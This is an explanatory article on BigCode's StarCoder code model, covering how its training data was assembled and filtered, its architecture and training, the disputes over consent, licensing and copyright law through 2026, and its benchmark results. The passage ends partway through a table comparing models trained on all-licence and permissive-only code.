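# StarCoder: BigCode's open code model and the dispute over its training data

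## How BigCode built StarCoder

StarCoder is a large language model that writes computer code. BigCode, an open research project led jointly by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it on 4 May 2023 together with StarCoderBase, the more general model it derives from. Both models predict the next token, a short piece of text averaging about three characters, from the tokens around it. Each has 15.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its predictions. A programmer can write a comment and get back a function, or leave a gap in a file and have the model fill it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a successor family released that year.

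BigCode took its training data from public GitHub repositories and kept only code under permissive licences, which excluded copyleft code. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any reuse, usually on condition that the copyright notice stays in place. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also allow reuse, but anyone who distributes a derived work must do so on the same terms.

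*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, calls a model "open-access" if its weights (its parameters) are public, even if its training data is not. Salesforce, for example, released the weights of its code model CodeGen-Mono but not the Python dataset used to train it. BigCode published both its models' weights and their training data.

### The project and its aims

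By early 2023 more than a million professional developers were using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose first model was OpenAI's code-cushman-001. OpenAI had not disclosed what code it trained that model on. A lawsuit over Copilot began in 2022, and one over the image generator Stable Diffusion followed in 2023. Raymond Li, a research engineer at ServiceNow and the StarCoder paper's first author, listed the practical problems with such secrecy in a talk, *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code* (2023). Outsiders cannot reproduce the work or check whether the test problems were already in the training data, and programmers cannot find out whether a model has learned from their code or ask to have that code removed.

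The idea for BigCode came from a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets. They modeled the project on BigScience, an earlier open collaboration that had produced the multilingual language model BLOOM. Anyone with a professional research background and time to give could apply to join. BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries by the day of StarCoder's release, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023).

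The two companies kept the final say through a steering committee, led by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, that ran the project and broke ties when a working group could not agree. The companies also paid for the computing and supplied the equivalent of six full-time employees. Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers put in at least as much time. The project initially aimed to build a 12-billion-parameter model that matched Codex, the OpenAI model thought to be code-cushman-001. By the public announcement in September 2022, the planned size had grown to 15 billion parameters.

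### SantaCoder, the trial model

Before committing to a run of that size, BigCode tested its choices on models of 1.1 billion parameters that handled only Python, Java and JavaScript. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiments. In each one, BigCode changed a single thing, trained a new model on 118 billion tokens (3.1 days on 96 GPUs) and compared it with a baseline. The main measure was pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's 100 attempts passes hidden tests. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming problems.

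Four of the experiments tested ways of picking out better code from a dataset that BigCode had already cleaned:

| Filter | Data removed | Effect on pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only repositories with at least 5 GitHub stars | over 60% of volume | 3 to 6 points lower |
| Drop files with almost no comments or almost nothing else | about 20% of volume | 0 to 2 points higher on HumanEval, mixed on MBPP |
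| Remove near-duplicate files more strictly | 16 to 20% of files | 1 to 3 points higher on HumanEval, 1 to 4 on MBPP |
| Drop files with few characters per token | 4 to 5% of volume | roughly none |

The result for stars was surprising because earlier projects had used stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a "like", as a sign of quality. The filter kept only popular projects, which left little data. Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the filtered model fell behind early in training. Neither model had run short of fresh files by then, so the kind of code that remained must have mattered as well as the amount.

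The final SantaCoder combined the comment filter with the stricter removal of duplicates and trained for twice as long, on 236 billion tokens. It beat Meta's InCoder, which has six times as many parameters, in all three languages, both at writing functions and at filling in a missing line. For StarCoder, BigCode kept the duplicate removal, the tokenizer design (a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens) and the basic architecture. It added a rough star count to the start of a random fifth of the files instead of filtering by stars, so that the model could learn what correlates with popularity while still seeing unpopular code.

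### Assembling the training data

BigCode drew StarCoder's training data from The Stack, a dataset that ServiceNow had built by listing active GitHub repositories, cloning them and detecting their licences. StarCoder used version 1.2, which excluded repositories whose owners had opted out and held 6.4 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages.

BigCode selected 86 languages from The Stack, choosing those that had more than 500 MB of data there or ranked in the top 50 of either of two popularity indices, and included their dialects. It excluded configuration languages and languages without active support. Swift, Apple's main programming language, was also missing, an omission Li and colleagues attributed to human error.

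Public code is full of copies, since programmers fork projects and paste in whole libraries. Exact copies are easy to find, but a file with one changed line is not an exact copy. BigCode therefore measured how far two files overlap. It treated each file as the set of all its runs of five consecutive words, and used the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs found in either:

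J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The threshold was 0.7. Two files with 100 distinct runs each cross it if they share 83, because together they contain 117 distinct runs and 83/117 is 0.71.

Checking every pair of files directly is infeasible because 20 million Java files make about 200 trillion pairs. MinHash instead gives each file a short signature. A hash function turns every run of words in the file into an effectively random number, and the signature records the smallest. Across two files together, each distinct run is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the files' minimums match exactly when they share that run. The probability of a match therefore equals the files' Jaccard similarity, and the fraction of matches over many hash functions gives a good estimate of it. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts files with partly matching signatures into the same bucket, so that only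 likely duplicates are compared.

StarCoder's deduplication settings came from SantaCoder. The Stack's first pipeline had compared single words at a similarity threshold of 0.85, and about 20% of the matches it found were false. Comparing longer runs of words reduced the false matches but missed more true ones. Ben Allal and colleagues also saw real duplicates with a similarity as low as 0.65, and they chose runs of five words and a threshold of 0.7 as a compromise.

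Much of the remaining data was not useful code. To find out how much, 18 volunteers from BigCode inspected samples from 300 file extensions. They read 50 to 100 files for each extension and judged whether a person had plausibly written them. On their advice, BigCode dropped 36 extensions and turned off the filter for very long lines in 27 others, where such lines were normal.

The volunteers' notes led to further filters. One removed XML files that carried the extension of some other language. Another removed files with less than 25% alphabetic characters, which were mostly stored numbers, though BigCode had to limit it to certain extensions because it also caught ordinary assembly code. Web pages stayed only if visible text made up at least a fifth of the file. The strictest rules applied to JSON and YAML, two formats that programs use mainly to store data and settings. As the figures from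 Li and colleagues show, the filters hardly touched languages such as Java and Python and removed nearly all of the JSON:

| Source | After duplicate removal (GB) | After filters (GB) | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 89.3 | 86.9 | 11.3% |
| Markdown | 75.3 | 74.9 | 9.8% |
| JavaScript | 141.7 | 64.7 | 8.4% |
| Python | 64.3 | 60.4 | 7.9% |
| HTML | 146.8 | 29.4 | 3.8% |
| JSON | 338.3 | 5.6 | 0.1% |

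Members debated whether to give some programming languages extra weight. The project decided to sample each in proportion to the amount of data it had, reasoning that the popular languages would serve the most users and that the largest of them were already similar in size. It made exceptions for JSON, YAML and CSS, cutting each to between 1 and 3 GB so that the model would learn the formats without memorising their contents.

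BigCode also trained the model on three other sources that record how programmers discuss and change code. The first was 54 GB of GitHub issues, the threads in which users report bugs and propose features. BigCode removed bot comments, very short threads and non-English threads, and generally preferred conversations between at least two people.

Git commits, the saved changes to a project, came next. Each example contained the code before the change, the programmer's message and the code after the change, so the message was much like an instruction and the new code like its result. Commits often alter one line of a long file, so a model trained only on whole files would mostly learn to copy. BigCode therefore included the full file only 20% of the time and otherwise used a window of up to 32 lines around the change. It kept 64 GB of commits but weighted them as if they totaled 32 GB. It did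 not remove duplicates from the commits because it lacked time.

The last source was 13 GB of Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix explanations, code and the code's output. BigCode turned some into plain scripts and kept others as sequences of text, code and output.

The project also redacted personal data and removed files that contained problems or solutions from the benchmarks it planned to use. Few files were removed because of the benchmarks, and Python lost the most, at 558. The finished dataset had 306 million files and came to about 800 GB. BigCode's dataset page, *StarCoder Training Dataset*, gives its size as about 250 billion tokens. StarCoderBase trained on one trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data.

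### Architecture

StarCoder is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with 40 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on information from earlier ones. Li explained the main design choices in terms of what programmers want from a coding tool: quick suggestions, cheap generation, room for a lot of surrounding code, and the ability to use code after the cursor as well as before it.

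The model can take in 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as SantaCoder. Attention compares each token with the others, so a sequence of that length involves up to 67 million comparisons in each of a layer's parallel units, called heads. FlashAttention made this practical by computing attention in small blocks, without storing the full table of comparisons.

A model that only ever predicts the next token cannot use code that lies after the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle training solves this by rearranging the text and leaves the model itself as it is. Take this function:

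```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

Suppose the training program cuts a three-line function into three parts, with the second line, `total = sum(xs)`, as the middle. It moves that line to the end and puts a special marker in front of each part. The model then reads the first line and the `return` line, which shows that the function needs a variable called `total`, before it has to produce the missing line. In an editor, the code before and after the cursor serves as the first and last parts, and the model produces the middle. BigCode did this to half of its source files and made the cuts at random characters, so that the model would also learn to resume in the middle of a word.

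The rearrangement slightly lowered benchmark scores. In the SantaCoder experiments, models trained with fill-in-the-middle scored 2 to 4 points lower on HumanEval at pass@100, and about 1 point lower on MBPP, than a model trained only from left to right. Earlier work at OpenAI had suggested that models could learn to fill in the middle without losing left-to-right performance. BigCode judged the ability worth the lower scores.

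Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To produce a new token, the head compares the new query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the result to mix their values. The earlier keys and values do not change, so the program caches them instead of computing them again. Each head usually has its own keys and values, but in multi-query attention all the heads share a single set and only the queries remain separate.

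StarCoder has 48 heads in each layer, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. At 16-bit precision a number takes 2 bytes. With separate keys and values, the cache for one full-length sequence would need

2 (key and value) × 40 layers × 48 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 8,192 tokens ≈ 8.05 GB.

With one shared set, the 48 becomes 1 and the total falls to about 0.17 GB. The difference matters most when one machine serves many users. At this precision the weights take 31 GB, which leaves 49 GB on an 80 GB GPU. If nothing else used that memory, it could hold six full-length caches with 48 sets each, or about 290 with one shared set.

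The SantaCoder experiments had also shown a modest loss from sharing keys and values across attention heads. The version with separate keys and values scored 1 to 4 points higher on HumanEval and 1 to 3 points higher on MBPP. But it had 1.3 billion parameters and the shared version had 1.1 billion, so part of its lead may have come from its size.

### The training run

BigCode had planned to train the large model on ServiceNow's machines but used a Hugging Face cluster of 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs. The model and its working data were too big for one GPU, so the team split each copy across 16 GPUs and ran 32 copies in parallel, each on different data. At every step, the copies together processed 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 4 million tokens, and then updated the shared parameters. After 250,000 steps, the model had trained on one trillion tokens.

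Li and colleagues report that training took 320,256 GPU-hours, or 26 days on 512 GPUs, though Li gave the time as 24 days in a talk. They estimate that it used about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and produced emissions of 16.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The run was stable apart from a few restarts. The team had chosen a number format that made training about 10% slower because it lowered the risk of a breakdown.

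This run produced StarCoderBase. To make StarCoder, BigCode trained it further on the Python part of the same data, for about two more passes, or 35 billion tokens. This took 8,500 steps at a lower learning rate, so each step changed the parameters less, and added only 3.5% to the training time. The team expected a Python specialist, and StarCoder did improve at Python, but it also remained capable in other languages and outperformed StarCoderBase in some of them. BigCode released both models under OpenRAIL-M, a licence that permits commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses.

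## Three views on training models with public code

BigCode selected code for StarCoder's training data by licence, without asking the programmers first. It published the dataset and let owners withdraw their repositories. Critics and defenders mostly agree on these facts but disagree about what programmers consent to when they publish code under a permissive licence. BigCode took the licence as a sign of willingness and added the opt-out because it knew the sign was imperfect. Some programmers think that anyone who wants to train on their code should ask first. Others think they gave permission for this and every other use when they chose the licence.

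### BigCode's middle course

Programmers use licences to tell others how they may reuse their work, and those who choose an open-source licence often want wide reuse. Hughes and colleagues base BigCode's case on that practice. They admit the case is weaker because many programmers chose their licences before code models became capable. To address this, BigCode let programmers opt out, an approach Hughes and colleagues place "between implicit and explicit consent".

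As a further safeguard, Hughes and colleagues write, BigCode kept only code under licences without an attribution clause, because nobody can guarantee that a model's output will credit the code behind it. But The Stack contains code under MIT and Apache 2.0, which both have such a clause, so BigCode cannot have applied the safeguard as described. BigCode's own terms of use tell people who download the dataset to obey any attribution clauses in the original licences, so the problem of credit remained.

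BigCode's other argument is that its dataset is open. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion thread on The Stack's page, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the dataset "a great practical middle ground", large enough to train good models yet more open and consensual than the usual method of scraping GitHub in secret. Li and colleagues add a legal reason for openness. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organisations that process personal data must tell people how they use it and let them correct or delete it, which is hard to do with a secret dataset.

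Delangue asked a critic who posts as ghisvail whether it would be better for companies to train in secret with no opt-out. Ghisvail called this a false dichotomy, since a company could also ask for permission. Delangue had already said that he would welcome an opt-in dataset and a version of robots.txt (a file that tells web crawlers what to leave alone) for code, and had asked whether anyone would lead the work. His comparison favors BigCode over companies that hide their data, but being more open than those companies is a lower standard than getting consent. Publishing the data also let others train on the same code, and people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, according to Hughes and colleagues.

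### Consent first

Ghisvail did not accept that silence about training amounted to permission, writing, "I never gave permission for this." A later commenter in *Opt-out form* argued more carefully that Apache 2.0 expressly grants a copyright licence, which is effectively consent as far as copyright goes. But research ethics has a stricter standard, informed consent, under which people must learn the likely consequences before they agree. Apache 2.0 is about 20 years old and predates AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of deep learning, so programmers who chose the licence in its early years could not have considered a model that writes code. The commenter thought The Stack was far better than what many companies do privately but would not call it consensual, and suggested that Hugging Face help design new licences.

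In July 2026, after the release of The Stack v3, the dispute reached NixOS, a Linux distribution whose main package collection is under the MIT licence. A contributor started a forum thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, to ask the project's leaders to withdraw its repositories. The contributor could not do this alone because BigCode lets only a repository's owner opt out, a rule it copied from GitHub, where the owner controls the repository. On a project with many authors, one person or organisation therefore decides for all of them.

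The contributor also argued that training breaks even the permissive MIT licence, which requires the copyright and permission notices to accompany "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. According to the contributor, the dataset breaches this requirement by storing source files apart from their notices, so users have to match them up again. The contributor said training breaches it too, because the notices are lost altogether and a programmer who receives code from the model cannot know whose notice to include.

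Other participants questioned both steps. One pointed out that the dataset's documentation describes a licence detection step, so BigCode had not left all of that work to users. Another said the condition covers only copies and substantial portions, and doubted that a model would often reproduce enough of a program to count. The licence does not define "substantial". The contributor's argument is strongest where a model repeats long passages word for word, and much weaker for ordinary output, which resembles many programs but copies none.

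Asking first would also take a lot of work. Li and colleagues note that model developers can hardly get explicit consent from so many people, and many repository owners publish no contact details. That explains why BigCode chose an opt-out, but people who stay silent have not agreed just because they are hard to reach.

Codeberg, a non-profit association that hosts free software projects, objects on broader grounds. In July 2026 its members adopted a pledge that Codeberg will not use its users' code or data to train generative AI. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) explains the association's reasons, many of which have little to do with copyright. Crawlers collecting training data request every page on the site, including every old version of every file, which slows it down for everyone. Demand from AI companies has also raised the price of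 hardware. A drive that Codeberg bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl also fear for collaboration, because people who use a model to write a single-use program from scratch no longer share the small tools that joint projects used to form around.

An opt-out cannot repair harms like these, because they come from the models' spread and would continue even if every author had consented. But the pledge binds only Codeberg. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues still invite everyone to copy the hosted code with git, and anyone who does can train a model on it.

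### The licence as permission

Several participants in the NixOS thread thought contributors had already consented through the licence. One asked why anybody who objected to their code being used for training would contribute to an MIT-licensed project, given that the licence lets people deal in the software "without restriction". As a young free software advocate, this participant had learned to imagine a worst enemy using the code in the least welcome way possible, and thought authors should publish only if the benefit to everyone else outweighed that. The participant also said that people with strong views about how others use their work should speak up "at licensing time, not long after the fact".

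The participant worried that licences would stop meaning anything, and was not defending large technology companies. Someone who builds on MIT-licensed code relies on the author not to withdraw permission when they dislike who is using it, and a company that trains models relies on the same promise as a student or a charity. Another participant recalled a programmer who took down a Ruby library after learning that the US immigration enforcement agency was using it. That participant understood the reaction but thought it had no place in open source.

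A participant who offered to bring the request before NixOS's steering committee was happy, for practical reasons, for models to learn from their own contributions. The participant argued that this would make models better at Nix, the language NixOS users configure their systems in, and that people would use models for Nix whether or not the models were good at it.

The weakness of this position is that it holds developers to the licence text but not the companies that train on their code. The MIT licence grants permission on a condition, and the participant who recalled the Ruby library accepted training only if companies obey the licence terms. Some developers also had no real chance to object when their code was licensed. Someone who published code in 2012 had no reason to think about training, and a contributor to a large project cannot change its licence alone.

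*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey paper on ethical sourcing, advises code owners who object to training to adopt "Non-AI" licences, which forbid it. These are not open-source licences in the usual sense, because they exclude a particular use. Even for a new project, an author who wants to allow every use except training therefore has to give up open-source licensing.

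### What affected programmers said

During the first stage of the opt-out process, BigCode asked people why they wanted to leave. Some preferred an opt-in system, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying them. Others feared being held legally liable if a model's output was traced back to their work. Some thought their code was too poor to learn from, or knew that it contained personal information. These last two concerns are not objections to training in principle. Hughes and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason. Everyone who answered had heard of the dataset and decided to leave it, so the responses help explain the objections but can't show how many programmers share them.

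BigCode members heard more favorable views in the interviews and workshops they held between January and March 2023. Most of the 50 participants felt neutral or positive about training on their permissively licensed code. All of them liked "Am I in The Stack", the tool for checking whether the dataset includes a person's repositories, and no interviewee wanted to opt out. Participants said it was better to know and to have a choice.

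BigCode found these people through the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, through The Turing Way, a community handbook on open research, and at workshops for Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival. Most were from North America or Europe, and they included research scientists, community managers and software engineers. People in these circles are more likely than most to favour sharing. They were also giving their opinions of the project to its own members, and one co-author of the governance card worked at the Turing Institute. The findings show that some well-informed people were content with BigCode's terms, but they do not indicate what programmers in general would choose.

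For their 2025 survey, Xu and colleagues advertised on social media and mailing lists and wrote to 831 addresses of researchers who had published on related subjects. To include people who had opted out, they also emailed 50 GitHub users who had asked BigCode to remove their code. They received 32 valid responses, 21 from researchers and only five from people who described themselves as software developers. Six of the 50 opt-out users replied, a rate of 12%, compared with 3.3% for the earlier invitations.

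When Xu and colleagues asked respondents to define ethical sourcing in their own words, 15 of the 32 mentioned licensing or copyright and six mentioned consent. Three of the six opt-out users called for opt-in. One of them wanted opt-in even for MIT-licensed code released before large language models became widespread. Asked whether any existing code model was ethically sourced, 22 of the 32 said no. The two who said yes named StarCoder and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One opt-out user praised OLMo 2 for not using data without consent, although its developers had also trained it on data from The Stack.

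Six replies cannot represent everyone who opted out, let alone the far larger number of programmers who never heard of the dataset. The invitation sent to opt-out users also began by reminding them of their request, which may have prompted them to think about consent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the response rate was low and that the survey probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. Their results do support the modest conclusion that the opt-out did not resolve the complaints of some people who used it.

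### The law in late 2026

US copyright law allows some uses of protected work without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. If training is fair use, a developer needs no licence to train, and BigCode's licence filter was voluntary. If it is not, the developer has to meet the conditions of each licence, including the MIT licence's rule about notices.

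One participant in the NixOS thread wrongly claimed that the US Supreme Court had already found training to be fair use. No US appeals court had ruled on the question when the thread began. The Third Circuit became the first to do so on 29 September 2026, and it ruled against the AI developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. The developer, a startup called Ross Intelligence, had built a legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database.

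It is unclear how broadly that decision applies. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in cases that do. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has since asked the full court to reconsider.

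The Supreme Court claim may be a garbled memory of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which another participant in the thread quoted. In June 2025 a federal district judge in California found that training language models on books to generate new text was "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose, which favours fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that the judge considered training separately from the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a central library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). A district court ruling does not bind other courts, and this one was about books.

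A further ruling may come from New York, where OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers and authors suing them have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In one, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Bartz* and that training harms an existing market for licences. The market argument fits books and news better than permissively licensed code, which authors already let people use for free.

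*Doe v. GitHub*, the 2022 lawsuit over Copilot, is about code, but it has not produced a ruling on fair use either. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. After two rounds of dismissals, they had three claims left, two for breach of contract and one under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That section forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms. The programmers gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without its notices.

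On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the section 1202 claim. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright management information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The programmers also argued that the companies broke the law when they used the code for training, but the court refused to consider this because they had raised it too late. The appeal did not cover the two contract claims.

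The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), calling it a big win for programmers and internet users. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that had backed the defendants, credited the court with saving AI training in the title of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026). In the text, however, the association accepts that AI-generated code can still lead to liability and that close similarity can be evidence that someone removed a notice.

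The decision weakens one legal route for programmers who want credit. It does not establish that models are exempt from the MIT licence, or address the moral complaint that nobody asked programmers for permission. Plaintiffs continue to file AI copyright lawsuits, with eight in November 2026 alone, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026).

### OpenRAIL-M and limits on use

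BigCode set its own conditions on the use of the finished models, and its licence caused a separate argument. The licence, OpenRAIL-M, lets anyone use, modify and share StarCoder without royalties, but forbids certain uses, such as generating malware.

A company that distributes an adapted version of StarCoder must include OpenRAIL-M's use restrictions, or similar ones, in its agreement with customers, and any customer who passes on a further version must do the same. Each distributor must also keep the model card, which describes what the model is for and where it fails, and supply one of at least equal quality with any modified version. Copyleft licences also extend their terms to derived works, but they do so to preserve every user's freedoms rather than to limit use.

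Those limits keep OpenRAIL-M from meeting the Open Source Definition, the criteria by which the Open Source Initiative judges licences. Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour. The definition makes no exception for harmful fields, partly because people disagree about which fields are harmful and partly because a user should not have to check a list before running a program. The participant in the NixOS thread who recalled the Ruby library likewise argued that software stops being open source once its author restricts who may use it.

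BigCode's reasons were practical. Hughes and colleagues cite research on risks specific to code models, which may recommend insecure code or help people write malware. Once BigCode published the weights, anyone could run StarCoder on their own machines, so BigCode could not monitor for abuse and cut off users the way a company hosting its own model can. A licence at least gave it legal grounds to object to misuse. Li and colleagues present StarCoder's version of the licence as more workable for companies than earlier ones, and they value its requirement to pass on model cards as a way to keep users informed.

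It is doubtful that these restrictions provide much protection. A licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who writes malware, and BigCode would have trouble finding out about the breach. The terms are more likely to influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but such a company has less reason to write malware. The restrictions are also hard to reconcile with BigCode's defence of its training data. The project relied on code that programmers had offered for any purpose, and the permissive licences on that code allowed BigCode to attach stricter terms to its model. But a programmer who wanted to share code for every purpose except training could not set that restriction under an open-source licence.

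## How well StarCoder performed and what the data limits cost

BigCode wanted StarCoder to match OpenAI's code-cushman-001, and it compared the two models mainly on short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. MBPP has several hundred simpler problems, each with a brief description and one or more example tests. In both sets, an answer counts as correct only if it passes every test.

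The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Models generate text partly at random, so a score based on one attempt per problem would depend a lot on luck. Li and colleagues therefore collected 200 answers to each problem from every open model, and 20 from models available only through a paid service. Each problem's score is the fraction of answers that pass, so 50 passes in 200 attempts scores 0.25. Pass@1 is the average of these scores over all problems.

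### Python results in 2023

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 33.6 | 52.7 |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 30.4 | 49.0 |
| CodeGen-Mono (Salesforce) | 16 billion | 29.3 | 35.3 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 65 billion | 23.7 | 37.7 |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 26.2 | 36.8 |
| code-cushman-001 (OpenAI) | 12 billion | 33.5 | 45.9 |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 45.9 | 60.3 |

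StarCoder was the best model with public weights in this comparison, but it was well behind code-davinci-002, OpenAI's stronger code model. Li and colleagues write that StarCoder outperformed code-cushman-001. That is true on MBPP, but the two effectively tied on HumanEval, where StarCoder's lead of 0.1 points equals about a sixth of one problem. When they reran HumanEval with slightly reformatted prompts and three fewer problems, code-cushman-001 fell to 30.7 and StarCoder stayed at 33.6. If formatting can move a score by almost three points, a gap of 0.1 isn't evidence that StarCoder is better.

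DS-1000 provides better evidence that StarCoder was ahead of code-cushman-001. Its 1,000 data science tasks, based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, are closer to everyday work than HumanEval's puzzles and require seven widely used Python libraries. StarCoder scored 26.0 to code-cushman-001's 18.1 and led in all seven libraries. Li and colleagues warn against relying on simple benchmarks, saying that CodeGen-Mono slightly beat both models on HumanEval and MBPP but did much worse on DS-1000. The warning is sensible, but CodeGen-Mono is behind both models on all three benchmarks in their own figures.

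The paper makes a similar slip about ODEX, a set of Python tasks written in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian. StarCoder scored 44.7 on the English tasks, against 31.9 for code-cushman-001. The paper says that StarCoderBase also beat every other model, but on the Spanish tasks StarCoderBase scored 30.1, below code-cushman-001's 31.9.

To test fill-in-the-middle, Li and colleagues hid one line of a working function and counted how often the model restored it exactly. StarCoder restored 62% of lines in Python, 73% in Java and 74% in JavaScript, compared with 31%, 49% and 51% for Meta's InCoder. An exact match is a strict standard, since a different line may work just as well. The comparison covered only InCoder and SantaCoder, both much smaller models, so it doesn't show how StarCoder would have done against OpenAI's models.

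Li and colleagues needed code that StarCoderBase had not trained on to test whether it benefited from its long context, so they used GPL repositories, which the licence filter had excluded from the training set. They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. With 8,000 tokens of context instead of 2,000, perplexity fell in all ten languages tested, from 2.01 to 1.79 in C++ and from 1.73 to 1.43 in PHP. Some overlap with the training data remains possible, because programmers copy permissively licensed files into GPL projects.

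### Other languages and security

Li and colleagues also tested the models on versions of HumanEval translated into 18 other programming languages. StarCoderBase beat the other open models in every language. Against code-cushman-001 it was ahead in eight of the 19 languages and behind in eleven, including Python, though in 13 of the 19 the gap was under three points. These are some of the scores:

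| Language | code-cushman-001 | StarCoderBase | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 30.59 | 30.56 | 31.55 |
| Java | 31.90 | 28.53 | 30.22 |
| Julia | 1.54 | 21.09 | 23.02 |
| R | 10.99 | 10.18 | 15.50 |
| Racket | 7.05 | 11.77 | 0.07 |
| Ruby | 28.63 | 17.25 | 1.24 |
| Swift | 22.12 | 16.74 | 22.74 |

The paper's text reports that code-cushman-001 led StarCoderBase by more than 5% in C++, Java, Ruby and Swift, but these figures show the two models tied in C++.

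The extra Python training that produced StarCoder left scores in most other languages roughly unchanged, and half of them improved slightly. StarCoder solved more than a fifth of the problems in Swift, the language missing from its training set. But its scores in Ruby and Racket fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues say that StarCoder stayed competitive in most languages and outperformed other open models, but they don't mention that it fell below CodeGeeX, an open model from Tsinghua University, in these two. They also don't explain the drop. It could come from one repeated formatting mistake that fails every test or from a real loss of skill, and pass@1 can't distinguish between them.

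The paper tested security with Asleep at the Keyboard, a benchmark of 40 scenarios in C and Python in which a careless completion would introduce a common vulnerability. Each model generated 25 completions per scenario, or 1,000 in all. The vulnerability appeared in 39.8% of StarCoderBase's valid completions and 42.3% of code-cushman-001's.

That small advantage disappears once invalid code is counted too. Only 85.5% of StarCoderBase's completions were valid, the lowest rate of the four models tested, compared with 96.4% for code-cushman-001. StarCoderBase produced valid code without the vulnerability in 51.5% of all 1,000 attempts, and code-cushman-001 did so in 55.6%. When StarCoderBase was also given the code after the gap, its rate of valid code rose to 98.7%. Li and colleagues' claim that it had the highest rate is true only under that condition. With or without the later code, more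 than a third of its valid completions were insecure.

### The cost of the licence filter

None of these results can measure how much performance BigCode lost by training only on permissively licensed code, because StarCoder differs from OpenAI's models in size and training as well as in data. The data limits could have hurt StarCoder a lot even though it tied with code-cushman-001, if its other differences made up for the loss. Code-davinci-002's lead could come entirely from having 11 times as many parameters.

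Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, had already run a fairer test. They trained small models of 350 million parameters on Python files, some on files from all repositories and others only on files from permissively licensed ones. They also varied whether they removed near-duplicates and, in a few later runs, files containing HumanEval or MBPP problems. The architecture, the settings and the amount of training (236 billion tokens) were the same each time, so any consistent difference between matching pairs comes from the licence filter. The pass@1 scores were:

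| Preparation of the data | HumanEval, all licences | HumanEval, permissive | MBPP, all licences | MBPP, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates kept | 13.11 | 10.99 | 17.41 | 11.60 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 16.60 | 13.94 | 22.99 | 15.94 |
| Near-duplicates and test problems removed | 17.34 | 12.89 | 21.82 | not reported |

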